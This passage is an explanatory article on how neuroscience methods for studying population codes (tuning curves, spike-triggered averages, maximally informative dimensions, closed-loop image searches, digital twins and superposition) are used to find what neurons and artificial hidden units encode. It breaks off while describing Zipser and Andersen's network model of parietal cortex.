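# Using ensemble coding methods from neuroscience to find what artificial network units encode

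## Neurons, hidden units and codes spread over groups

Ensemble coding, also known as population coding, is the representation of information by the joint activity of a group of neurons. Some of neuroscientists' methods for studying it find the sights, sounds or movements that drive a group of neurons, while others infer from the group's activity what an animal is seeing or is about to do. Artificial neural networks, which are used in image recognition and chatbots, consist of layers of simple computing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does its task, but nobody decides what the units in the inner layers, called hidden units, should represent. To find out what they represent, researchers have borrowed many of the neuroscientists' methods, although a hidden unit resembles a neuron only loosely.

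Psychologists also use the name "ensemble coding" for a theory of how people perceive sets of objects. According to that theory, a person who glances at a crowd or at the leaves of a tree takes in a summary, such as the average size, and few of the individual items. In experiments that Dan Ariely published in 2001, people judged the average size of a set of shapes accurately but did badly at saying whether a particular shape had been in the set. This theory has no special connection with groups of neurons, and it plays no part in what follows.

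### What researchers record

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. The spikes of one neuron look much alike, so researchers mostly study how many there are and when they occur. An electrode in the brain picks up several nearby cells at once, so their spikes have to be separated before they can be counted. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of population methods, describes the usual steps. Software filters out the slow part of the voltage signal, marks each crossing of a threshold as a candidate spike, and sorts the candidates by waveform shape into clusters, each presumably from one cell. People often correct the clusters by hand, so identifying a single neuron in a recording is partly a matter of inference.

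The researchers then count the spikes in each time bin and divide by the bin's length. Six spikes in 200 milliseconds is a firing rate of 30 spikes per second. Since the same stimulus rarely produces exactly the same spikes twice, they usually average over many presentations.

For a hidden unit there is nothing to sort or average. The unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ:

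h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights 0.5 and −3, and the constant 1, the total is −1 and the unit's output, called its activation, is 0. If the second input falls to 0, the total and the activation are both 2. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for units inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer computes the formula separately at every position in a text.

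Both kinds of measurement fit into the same sort of table, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron or unit. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | Neuron 1 (spikes per second) | Neuron 2 (spikes per second) | Hidden unit 1 (activation) | Hidden unit 2 (activation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 42 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Green apple | 35 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Red car | 11 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

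A real recording also has a time axis, since firing rates change from moment to moment. At any one moment, though, the response of N neurons to a stimulus is a vector of N numbers, and so are the activations of a layer of N units. Each row of the table is then a point in a space with one axis per neuron or unit. Most of the methods need only these points, so researchers can use almost the same arithmetic on a brain and on a network, though the results may not mean the same thing in both.

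### One unit per item, or many

The simplest code gives each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, or distributed code, many units together represent each item, and each unit helps to represent many items. The extreme case of a local code in the brain would be a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out that this idea began as a joke. They add that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which people often cite as a real example, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

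Colour vision is a familiar example of a distributed code. The human eye has three types of cone, the receptors for daylight vision, and each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths that overlaps with the others. A cone's output depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a dim light at the wavelength it absorbs best and a bright light at another wavelength can produce the same output. The following outputs are made up, but their pattern roughly matches the eye's.

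| Light | Short-wavelength cone | Medium-wavelength cone | Long-wavelength cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| Green | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Yellow | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Red | 0 | 12 | 50 |

An output of 50 from the long-wavelength cone fits both yellow and red. An output of 30 from the medium-wavelength cone fits both green and yellow. Together, the outputs distinguish all four lights, and because they vary in small steps, they can distinguish many more. The eye can therefore tell yellow from red without having a yellow cone. The code does lose the difference between physically different mixtures of light that produce the same three outputs, so those mixtures look identical. Screens use this effect to make yellow from red and green light.

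Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart showed that broad tuning can reduce the number of units needed to encode a value accurately. They considered binary units that encode the position of a dot. Each unit is on whenever the dot lies inside its circular zone. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of crossings measures how accurately the code represents position. A line crosses more zones if the zones are larger. In a plane, accuracy is proportional to n × r, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones; in k dimensions, it is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. If the zones were small and did not overlap, accuracy would grow only as the kth root of the number of units.

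This only works if few things are present at once. With many dots in the plane, each large zone contains several of them, and different arrangements of dots produce the same pattern of activity. Hinton and colleagues also describe a side effect of similar items having similar patterns. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections carries over to gorillas. This is useful if gorillas do like onions, but it causes interference when the items are unrelated.

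### From single cells to populations

The idea that groups of cells carry information predates the equipment for recording from them. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a set of connected cells that can briefly act together as a closed system. One cell could belong to several assemblies. Hebb's proposal was theoretical, and algorithms that look for assemblies in recordings came much later. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, a history of the book, traces its influence on research into memory, machine intelligence and robotics.

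Electrodes mostly recorded one neuron at a time, and the results, especially in the visual system, were good enough to make the single cell look like the right unit of study. In 1972, the vision scientist Horace Barlow set out this view as five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. He proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. He also proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. This view is less extreme than the grandmother cell, since several neurons are active at once, but each neuron still has its own meaning, which an experimenter could hope to find by studying one cell at a time.

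Work on artificial networks in the 1980s leaned towards codes spread over many units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observed that a network with only input and output units has no internal representation and must use the coding provided by the outside world. Hidden units provide an internal representation, which training shapes. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described concepts as patterns of activity over many units, and found that a trained network had learned such patterns by itself. Researchers soon applied population methods to hidden units. In 1991, as Barez and colleagues recount, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to trace how the state of a small language network's hidden layer moved from word to word.

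In neuroscience, the population view gained ground later. According to Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, this happened because electrodes can now sample hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and because many neurons outside the early sensory areas have responses too tangled to interpret individually. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) traces the change through a 2015 article by Rafael Yuste, which proposed that ensembles and circuits are functional units of the brain, to Saxena and Cunningham, who named the new position the "neural population doctrine" in 2019.

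In the wide sense, an ensemble, or population, is any group of neurons or units whose joint activity researchers take to carry information. The three cone types are an ensemble in this sense, whether or not they tend to be active together. Yuste and Cossart, in *Neuronal ensembles*, define the word more narrowly, as a group with "recurring patterns of coordinated activity". "Cell assembly" is a clearer name for this narrow sense, which is close to Hebb's idea.

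Nobody has shown that single neurons are uninformative. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends studying their tuning. It argues that biological constraints limit which algorithms a brain can use and shape how single cells respond, so a cell's tuning can indicate which algorithm the brain is using. How informative single neurons are may also differ between brain areas. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that population codes are common in motor control and seem to be less common in visual areas.

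### Encoding and decoding

A researcher with a table of responses can ask which stimuli drive the activity, which is the encoding question. For a single unit, this means reading down a column. A plot of the unit's average response against one property of the stimulus, such as wavelength, is its tuning curve. The decoding question is what someone could infer about the stimulus from the activity, which means reading across a row. A decoder is a rule, usually fitted to data, that turns a row into an estimate. A classic example is the population vector, which estimates the direction of an arm movement from the activity of many neurons in motor cortex.

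In terms of probability, encoding concerns P(r | s), the chance of response r given stimulus s, and decoding concerns P(s | r). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(s | r) = P(r | s) × P(s) / P(r)

Decoding therefore also requires P(s), the probability of each stimulus. Even then, knowing how a cell responds to each stimulus can leave us unable to infer the stimulus from the response. A physiologist may know the tuning curve of the long-wavelength cone exactly and still be unable to tell from an output of 50 whether the light was yellow or red.

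A population of neurons may not use the information that researchers can decode from it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points to recent work, mostly in mice, in which researchers decoded many kinds of information, such as what the animal was seeing, from populations all across the brain. It is doubtful that all of those populations use all of this information.

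### Directions, mixed selectivity and superposition

In a distributed code, the quantity of interest is often a combination of units. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit in a layer, and the activity along it is the weighted sum of the units' activations. In the cone table, if the long-wavelength cone has a weight of 1, the medium-wavelength cone −1 and the short-wavelength cone 0, the sum is −5 for green, 20 for yellow and 38 for red. This orders the three lights on a green-to-red scale that neither cone provides alone. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit, so a search for meaningful units covers only a small subset of the possible directions. In research on artificial networks, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction. Barez and colleagues regard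 this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

Mixed selectivity means that a neuron responds to a combination of variables. One way to look for it, which Bayones and colleagues describe, is to fit the firing rate as a weighted sum:

r = β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂

Here p₁ might be the frequency of a vibration on a monkey's fingertip and p₂ the choice the monkey is about to report. If β₁ and β₂ both differ clearly from zero, the neuron encodes both variables. Often the mixing is also nonlinear. For example, a neuron might fire only when a high frequency coincides with one particular choice, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce that behaviour. In work on artificial networks, the closest term to "mixed selectivity" is "polysemantic", which describes a unit that responds strongly to several things. Some authors treat the two terms as equivalent, but neuroscientists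 usually have in mind variables that belong to one task, while the things that drive a polysemantic unit tend to look unrelated.

Superposition is a stronger claim and concerns a whole layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, or units. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activity along one also produces some activity along others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. A code can be distributed without superposition, as when ten units jointly represent five features along five perpendicular directions.

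Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with a drawing exercise in which two units represent amounts of red, green and blue. Only two directions can be perpendicular in a plane, so the three colours' directions are spaced 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with one third red and nothing else, lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue partly cancel the red. The two activations alone therefore can't distinguish these colours. But if every colour contains at most two of the three ingredients, salmon is ruled out and each point corresponds to one colour. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, in which only a few features are present at a time.

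Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic units alone do not show that it occurs there. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

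## Finding the stimuli that drive neurons and groups of neurons

To find out what drives a neuron, experimenters show an animal many stimuli and compare the responses. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 100 by 100 pixels, and a recording session is long enough to show only several thousand. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about where the effective stimuli are likely to be. The oldest methods rely on strong assumptions because the experimenter picks which property to vary, while newer ones base more of that choice on the data. Most of this research studies vision and looks at one neuron at a time, though several of the methods also work on groups.

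### Tuning curves and receptive fields

To measure how a neuron's response depends on orientation, an experimenter might show striped patterns at eight angles, repeat each angle 20 times in random order, and average the spike counts for each angle. Each average is one point on the tuning curve. The higher the peak rises above the rest of the curve, the more selective the neuron is.

Receptive-field mapping does the same for position. A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. In a typical procedure, a monkey looks steadily at one point while a single black or white dot jumps to a new place every 30 milliseconds. The experimenter records where the dot was shortly before each spike and fits a bell-shaped bump to those positions, which gives the field's centre and width.

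Methods like these produced most of the textbook facts about the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 neurons respond to edges and bars at a particular orientation. The responses of the neurons they named simple cells also depend on exactly where the light and dark parts fall. A Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, describes well the pattern that drives a simple cell most strongly. Complex cells respond to the right orientation anywhere within a larger region.

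A tuning curve only covers a property that the experimenter thought to test. This limitation matters more in later visual areas, such as V4, which is midway along the object recognition pathway, and inferior temporal cortex, which is at its end. By testing hand-picked images, experimenters have found neurons there that respond to curved outlines, hands or faces. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, argue that the field may have missed properties that describe these neurons better. For example, they note that a neuron that responds to faces might have a clear peak in its curvature tuning curve, even though curvature alone could not explain its selectivity.

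### Averaging the stimuli that precede spikes

Reverse correlation does without a chosen property. The experimenter shows random stimuli, such as frames of visual noise, and averages the ones that came just before spikes. If sₜ is the stimulus at time t, written as a list of pixel values, and rₜ is the number of spikes that follow it, the spike-triggered average is

STA = Σ rₜsₜ / Σ rₜ

Suppose a neuron's firing depends on the stimulus only through one weighted sum of the pixels, w·s, followed by some nonlinear function. The weights w are the neuron's filter. If the spike-triggered average (the average of the stimuli that preceded spikes) is not zero, it points in the same direction as w, as long as the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning that no direction in stimulus space is more likely than any other. Gaussian white noise, in which each pixel takes an independent value from the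 same bell curve, meets this condition. Rajan and Bialek (2012) stress in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses to natural signals* that this result is a theorem, not a rule of thumb. If its conditions do not hold, the average need not correspond to anything about the neuron.

The proof uses symmetry. Any stimulus has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. Reversing the second part gives another stimulus that is equally likely and has the same weighted sum, so it produces the same response on average. The parts at right angles therefore cancel in the average.

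An example with two pixels and three neurons is enough to show how the method can succeed and fail. Each pixel is +1 or −1 at random, so the four possible stimuli are equally common.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Spikes from neuron A | Spikes from neuron B | Spikes from neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron A produces max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) spikes. Its spike-triggered average is (3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)) / 4 = (1, 0.5), which points in the same direction as its weights, (2, 1).

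Neuron C has the same weights, but it fires one spike if 2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2 and none otherwise. Only the stimulus (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, so the average is also (1, 1), which is the wrong direction. The four stimuli are the corners of a square, which is not a spherically symmetric arrangement, and neuron A's average was right only because of the particular shape of its response function. With Gaussian noise as the stimulus, the average would point in the right direction for both neurons.

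Neuron B produces |x₁ + x₂| spikes, so it responds equally to a stimulus and to its negative. Its average is (2 × (1, 1) + 2 × (−1, −1)) / 4 = (0, 0). Gaussian noise would not help here, since the negatives would still cancel. But the neuron plainly does respond to something, and the covariance of the stimuli reveals it. The spike-triggered covariance method compares how the stimuli vary before spikes with how they vary overall:

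ΔC = C(before spikes) − C(all stimuli)

Over all four stimuli, the variance is 1 in every direction. Before neuron B's spikes the two pixels are always equal, so the variance along the diagonal (1, 1) rises to 2, which shows that this direction matters. The variance along the other diagonal, (1, −1), falls to 0, but this direction looks important only because two binary pixels with a large sum cannot also differ. In Gaussian noise, the sum and the difference are independent, so only the variance along (1, 1) would change. Rajan and Bialek note that for Gaussian stimuli, the number of filters that the neuron's response depends on equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of ΔC, which is the number of independent directions along which the variance changes.

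Neuron B is a simplified version of a complex cell. The usual model of a complex cell has two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. It squares the filters' outputs and adds them, so the response stays the same when the stripes in the image shift. Covariance analysis finds both filters.

Some invariances are harder for the covariance method to handle. Rajan and Bialek simulated an auditory neuron that responds to the power in a band of frequencies, whatever the exact timing of the sound wave. When the neuron smoothed that power over a long enough time, the method returned many filters, which were time-shifted copies of one another. The neuron responded to one feature, but describing it with linear filters took many dimensions. Rajan and Bialek therefore suggest searching for a "stimulus energy", a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, instead of a weighted sum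 of inputs. For neuron B, the energy would be (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², a single number that determines the response.

### Using natural stimuli

Noise is a poor stimulus for many neurons, so experimenters often prefer photographs or recorded sounds. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, which blurs the spike-triggered average. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the stimuli's covariance matrix removes the blur if the stimuli are Gaussian, but photographs are not, and the correction can fail badly. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a simple cell with a known filter and presented it with 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs. The corrected average had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 is a perfect match. More data would not have improved it, because they calculated the average from the model's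 exact firing probabilities, which is equivalent to using an infinitely long recording.

Their alternative is the method of maximally informative dimensions. For a candidate direction v, they project every stimulus onto v to get a single number x. They then compare the distribution of x before spikes with its distribution over all stimuli:

I(v) = Σ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)]

If x is unrelated to the spikes, the two distributions are the same and I(v) is zero. A computer adjusts v to maximize I(v), sometimes accepting a v with lower I(v) to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. For the simulated simple cell, this gave an overlap of 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes. The calculation does not require Gaussian stimuli.

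The method also shows when to stop looking for more filters. By presenting the same stimuli repeatedly, an experimenter can measure how much information a spike carries in total, without any model of the neuron. If one direction accounts for less than that, the experimenter searches for two directions at once, and so on. For a simulated complex cell, Sharpee and colleagues found that the best single direction captured about 60 per cent of the total. A random direction often did as well, because the pixels of photographs are so strongly correlated. Two directions captured about 90 per cent, as much as the cell's true filters did. Another test used spoken English and Russian prose as stimuli for the same simulated auditory neuron. The spike-triggered averages differed between the languages, but the most informative directions were almost identical.

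All of these tests used simulated neurons, for which the right answer was known. Real recordings limit the method further, because its error grows in proportion to the number of pixels and shrinks only in proportion to the number of spikes. The method also assumes that a few weighted sums of pixels determine the response. This assumption is reasonable for V1 but much less so for a neuron that responds to faces in many positions and sizes. Ponce and colleagues say that spike-triggered averaging of noise has not produced useful results in higher visual areas.

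### Searching for images during the recording

In a closed-loop search, the responses to one batch of images determine the next batch during the recording. Ponce and colleagues did this in inferior temporal cortex with a generative network, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. The network had learned the statistics of photographs from more than a million examples, so the search covered a wide range of shapes and textures without anyone having to specify them beforehand.

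Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, and a computer counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. A genetic algorithm kept the ten best lists of numbers and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. This continued for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours. The experimenters also showed a fixed set of reference images throughout, to check whether the neuron itself was becoming more or less responsive.

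In 45 of 46 experiments, on six monkeys, the firing rate in response to the evolving images changed significantly, and the average increase for each animal was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. Responses to the reference images stayed level or fell slightly. Responses to the best evolved image and the best natural image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. At one site where natural images produced slightly stronger responses, those images showed an animal-care worker, whom the monkey saw daily, in a protective mask and gown.

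The evolved images rarely show a recognizable object. Those evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape with a smaller, pinkish round region on top that contained dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images tested later, this neuron responded best to monkeys' torsos and faces, so the evolved image makes some sense in hindsight. Images evolved for other sites showed a black dot on a tan background or a small black square. Natural images that resembled the evolved ones, as measured by a layer of an image-recognition network, drove the same neurons more strongly than images that did not.

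Ponce and colleagues checked the method in V1, where they could compare its results with the neurons' known orientation tuning curves. The orientations in the evolved images correlated with the tuning curves at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

We still can't prove that a closed-loop search has found the best possible stimulus. Repeated searches with the same neuron gave images that shared some features and differed in others. The differences might reflect noise, an invariance in the neuron, or different peaks of the response. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron must have a single best stimulus.

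### Digital twins

A closed-loop search takes hours of an animal's time for one target. An alternative is to record responses to several thousand images, fit a network that predicts them, and search the network instead. Neuroscientists call such a network a digital twin of the recorded neurons. It usually has a core, which turns an image s into a list of visual features φ(s), and a separate readout for each neuron:

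predicted response of neuron n = g(wₙ·φ(s) + bₙ)

The core often comes from a network that has already learned to classify photographs, so researchers only have to fit the readouts to the recordings. Since they know every weight, they can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response. They start from noise and repeatedly change all the pixels in the direction that raises the prediction, while holding the overall contrast fixed. The result is the neuron's most exciting input. Researchers use the same procedure on the hidden units of artificial networks, where they call it activation maximisation.

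The image that most excites a model neuron is only a prediction about the real neuron until researchers show it to the animal. Edgar Walker and colleagues tested such predictions in mouse V1 in 2019. They trained a network on the responses of thousands of neurons to natural images, synthesised the image it predicted would excite each selected neuron most, and showed these images to the same neurons. The synthetic images drove the neurons significantly better than the control images did. Many had complex shapes that looked quite unlike Gabor functions, which had long been the standard account of what V1 neurons respond to.

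Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, ran a similar test in macaque V4. They used an artificial network as a model of the visual pathway and synthesised images to drive chosen recording sites to higher firing rates than natural images had produced. They succeeded at most of the sites.

Both experiments support the use of digital twins, but neither shows that a twin finds everything that matters about a neuron. Ponce and colleagues compared images from their closed-loop search with images optimised on network models of the same kind of neuron, and the closed-loop images drove the neurons more strongly. The main advantage of a twin is scale. Its predictions take very little compute, so researchers can screen far more images than an animal could view, and they can look for the images that drive a neuron least as well as those that drive it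 most.

### Features that suppress a neuron

Searching for a neuron's best stimulus fits the view of the neuron as a detector that stays silent until its feature appears. In a study published in 2026, neuroscientists used digital twins to examine the low end of neurons' response ranges. They recorded neurons in V1 and V4 while macaques looked at between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. They then built twins of these neurons and kept those whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average responses to new images. This left 443 of the 453 V1 neurons and 205 of the 394 V4 neurons, so the V4 results describe the more predictable neurons in that area.

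The researchers then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and sorted each neuron's predicted responses from lowest to highest. Some neurons behaved much like detectors, staying nearly silent for most images and firing strongly for a few. Many others fired steadily when the screen was grey, and some images raised their rates above that baseline while others lowered them. There was no gap between the two kinds. For convenience, the researchers labelled neurons "non-sparse" if their responses had a skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) below 2.

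For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers found the most and least exciting images by screening the photographs and by synthesising images from noise. All the images had the same overall contrast within the receptive field, so the least exciting ones were not simply fainter. The least exciting images had as much in common with one another as the most exciting ones did. The researchers measured this similarity with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. In V4, both the ten most exciting and the ten least exciting images were significantly more alike than random images for all 168 non-sparse neurons. In V1, this was true of the most exciting images for 293 of 315 neurons and of the least exciting images for 281.

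A typical neuron of this kind has one feature that excites it and another that suppresses it below baseline. A V4 neuron might fire faster for one combination of outline and colour and slower for another. In V1, stripes at right angles to a neuron's best orientation were already known to suppress it, but the suppressing images also differed from the exciting ones in texture and in the spacing and position of the stripes. The standard models do not predict this. The least exciting images for a simulated simple cell were shifted copies of its best pattern, and those for a simulated complex cell had nothing in common. The researchers saw no consistent relation between a neuron's exciting and suppressing features.

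Much of this evidence comes from the twins. The researchers did not show the synthesised suppressing images to the monkeys, but they checked the predictions against responses already recorded to 75 or 150 test images. For non-sparse neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually produced a firing rate below baseline. For sparse neurons, the prediction was hardly better than chance, because most images left those neurons near their minimum rate. Separately trained networks, which had a different design for V4, also predicted extreme responses to the synthesised images. These checks make it unlikely that suppression is an artefact of a single model, but they don't show how strongly the synthesised images would suppress the actual cells.

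The two features leave much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. The researchers placed about 200,000 computer-generated images on a plane according to their similarity to a neuron's most exciting and least exciting images. For non-sparse V4 neurons, a linear fit on this plane explained an average of 23 per cent of the variance in the predicted responses, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced the two extremes. Replacing only the least exciting image made little difference for sparse neurons but worsened the fit for non-sparse ones, so the suppressing feature does help explain the responses of non-sparse neurons.

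Suppression might let a neuron carry more information. A noiseless neuron that is silent for 95 per cent of images and fires at a fixed rate for the rest conveys about 0.29 bits per image. One that is equally often above, at and below its baseline conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The gain depends on the exciting and suppressing features both being common in what the animal sees, and steady firing uses energy. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis about why such neurons exist. They found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse, so the reason is probably not specific to primates.

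A list of the stimuli that most excite a neuron can miss half of its selectivity, because firing below baseline also carries information. A search that only maximizes the firing rate will not find the stimuli that suppress it.

### Describing neurons in words

Extreme images still need interpreting, which people do by eye. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using the same macaque recordings and digital twins. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each image. For every neuron, it then summarised what the captions of the 15 most exciting images had in common. For non-sparse neurons, it did the same with the 15 least exciting images. For one V4 neuron, for example, it described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

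The program tested a description by having an image generator draw new pictures from it and the twin predict the neuron's responses. Because language models are poor at specifying exact positions and sizes, the program also shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to get the most extreme response. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, served as a control. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture produced a more extreme response than 95 per cent of natural images.

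| Area and type of description | Pictures drawn from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

In V1, the descriptions mentioned oriented edges and the spacing of stripes, although nobody had told the model what V1 neurons respond to. This is good evidence that the procedure works, because it is well established that V1 neurons respond to these features. The suppressing descriptions did much worse in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that too many different images may suppress such a neuron for a single description to cover, or that words and image generators capture fine differences in orientation and spacing poorly.

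The percentages are easy to over-read, because a picture can be among the top 5 per cent and still drive the neuron less than the images that led to the description. More importantly, Lad and colleagues tested the pictures only on the twins, not on a monkey. The captioning model, the image generator and the twin had all learned from similar photographs, so they may match one another on such images better than they match the neurons. This might make the figures too high, but it can't explain the whole effect, because the random photographs had the same advantage and did far worse. Lad and colleagues also say that the descriptions revealed no new kinds of tuning in either area.

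### Driving a group

Tuning curves, spike-triggered averages and most exciting images each describe one neuron at a time. Applying them to a hundred neurons gives a hundred separate descriptions, even if the experimenter recorded all the neurons at once. To find stimuli that drive the group, the experimenter has to define a strong group response, and there are several reasonable definitions.

The triggering event can involve several cells. Sharpee and colleagues point out that their method works unchanged if synchronous spikes replace single spikes, and a spike-triggered average can use synchronous spikes too. Suppose that one neuron fires whenever pixel 1 is +1 and another fires whenever pixel 2 is +1. Their separate averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the average before joint spikes is (1, 1). Joint spikes are rarer than single spikes, so this approach needs more data.

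Ponce and colleagues ran the closed-loop search on the mean firing rate across an array of up to 32 recording sites in three monkeys. The mean rose in all three, but the share of individual sites whose rates increased was 61 per cent in one monkey, 93 per cent in another and 99.5 per cent in the third. An image can therefore raise a group's average response without raising the responses of many of its members. Where the sites had similar preferences, the image looked like those produced by searches on single sites. Searching on the average is most informative about a group whose members already respond to similar images.

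Bashivan and colleagues set the harder goal of making one V4 site active while holding the others at baseline. This requires a different image from the one that drives the target best. In the two-pixel world, suppose neuron A, with weights (2, 1), has a neighbour that responds with max(0, x₁ + 2x₂). The stimulus (1, 1) gives neuron A its maximum of 3 spikes, but it also gives the neighbour 3. The stimulus (1, −1) gives neuron A only 1 spike, but it separates the two neurons much better because the neighbour doesn't fire.

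Activating one V4 site while keeping the others quiet would be easy if each site responded to a separate part of the visual field, since the rest of the image could be blank. Bashivan and colleagues also tried it with sites whose receptive fields overlapped, and achieved partial control. The synthesised images raised the target site's activity relative to its neighbours' but did not silence the neighbours completely. The researchers expect better models to give better control. The experiment is a demanding test of the model, which has to predict how the neurons differ as well as what they share. It also changes neural activity only through the eyes, unlike experiments that stimulate the cells directly.

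Holding all sites but one at baseline is a special case of moving a population's activity in a chosen direction. Researchers have since designed experiments on inferior temporal cortex with this more general aim. They record responses from about ten sites on one day, fit combinations of model units to them overnight, and then use the model to find small changes to ordinary photographs that should push the sites' joint activity in the chosen direction.

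The 2026 recordings from V1 and V4 suggest why neighbours are hard to separate. An image that strongly excited one neuron tended to excite many others in the same area, and an image that suppressed one neuron was unusually likely to strongly excite or suppress others. Images chosen for one monkey's neurons had similar effects on the twins of another monkey's neurons. The neurons in an area seem to share a set of features, which excite some cells and suppress others, so changing the input to one cell usually changes the input to many others.

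Images can also be related to a whole population's response without choosing a target. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together using recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1. One network turns an image into a small map of features, and the other turns the population's response into a map of the same size. They were trained so that the maps match when the response belongs to the image. Given a new response, the system picked the right image out of 280 in 36.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.4 per cent by chance. Its accuracy depended mainly on the coarse layout of light and dark in the image and on a small subset of strongly responding neurons. Fine detail and the kind of object in the picture contributed little.

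## Running the same stimulus searches on hidden units

Hidden units are far easier to test than neurons. A researcher can show a network a million small images in a few minutes, record every unit at once, and repeat the test with identical results. Researchers began running physiologists' stimulus tests on hidden units in the late 1980s, soon after back-propagation became popular. Back-propagation made hidden layers practical to train by calculating how a small change to each connection would change a network's errors.

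### Mapping hidden units like neurons

David Zipser and Richard Andersen wanted to explain neurons in area 7a, a part of the monkey's parietal cortex involved in locating objects. To know where an object is relative to its head, an animal has to combine the position of the object's image on the retina with the position of its eyes. Zipser and Andersen gave a network these two inputs and trained it to output the object's position relative to the head. They then mapped the hidden units as though they were neurons, recording each unit's response to a stimulus at 17 places on the retina and measuring how the response changed with eye position.

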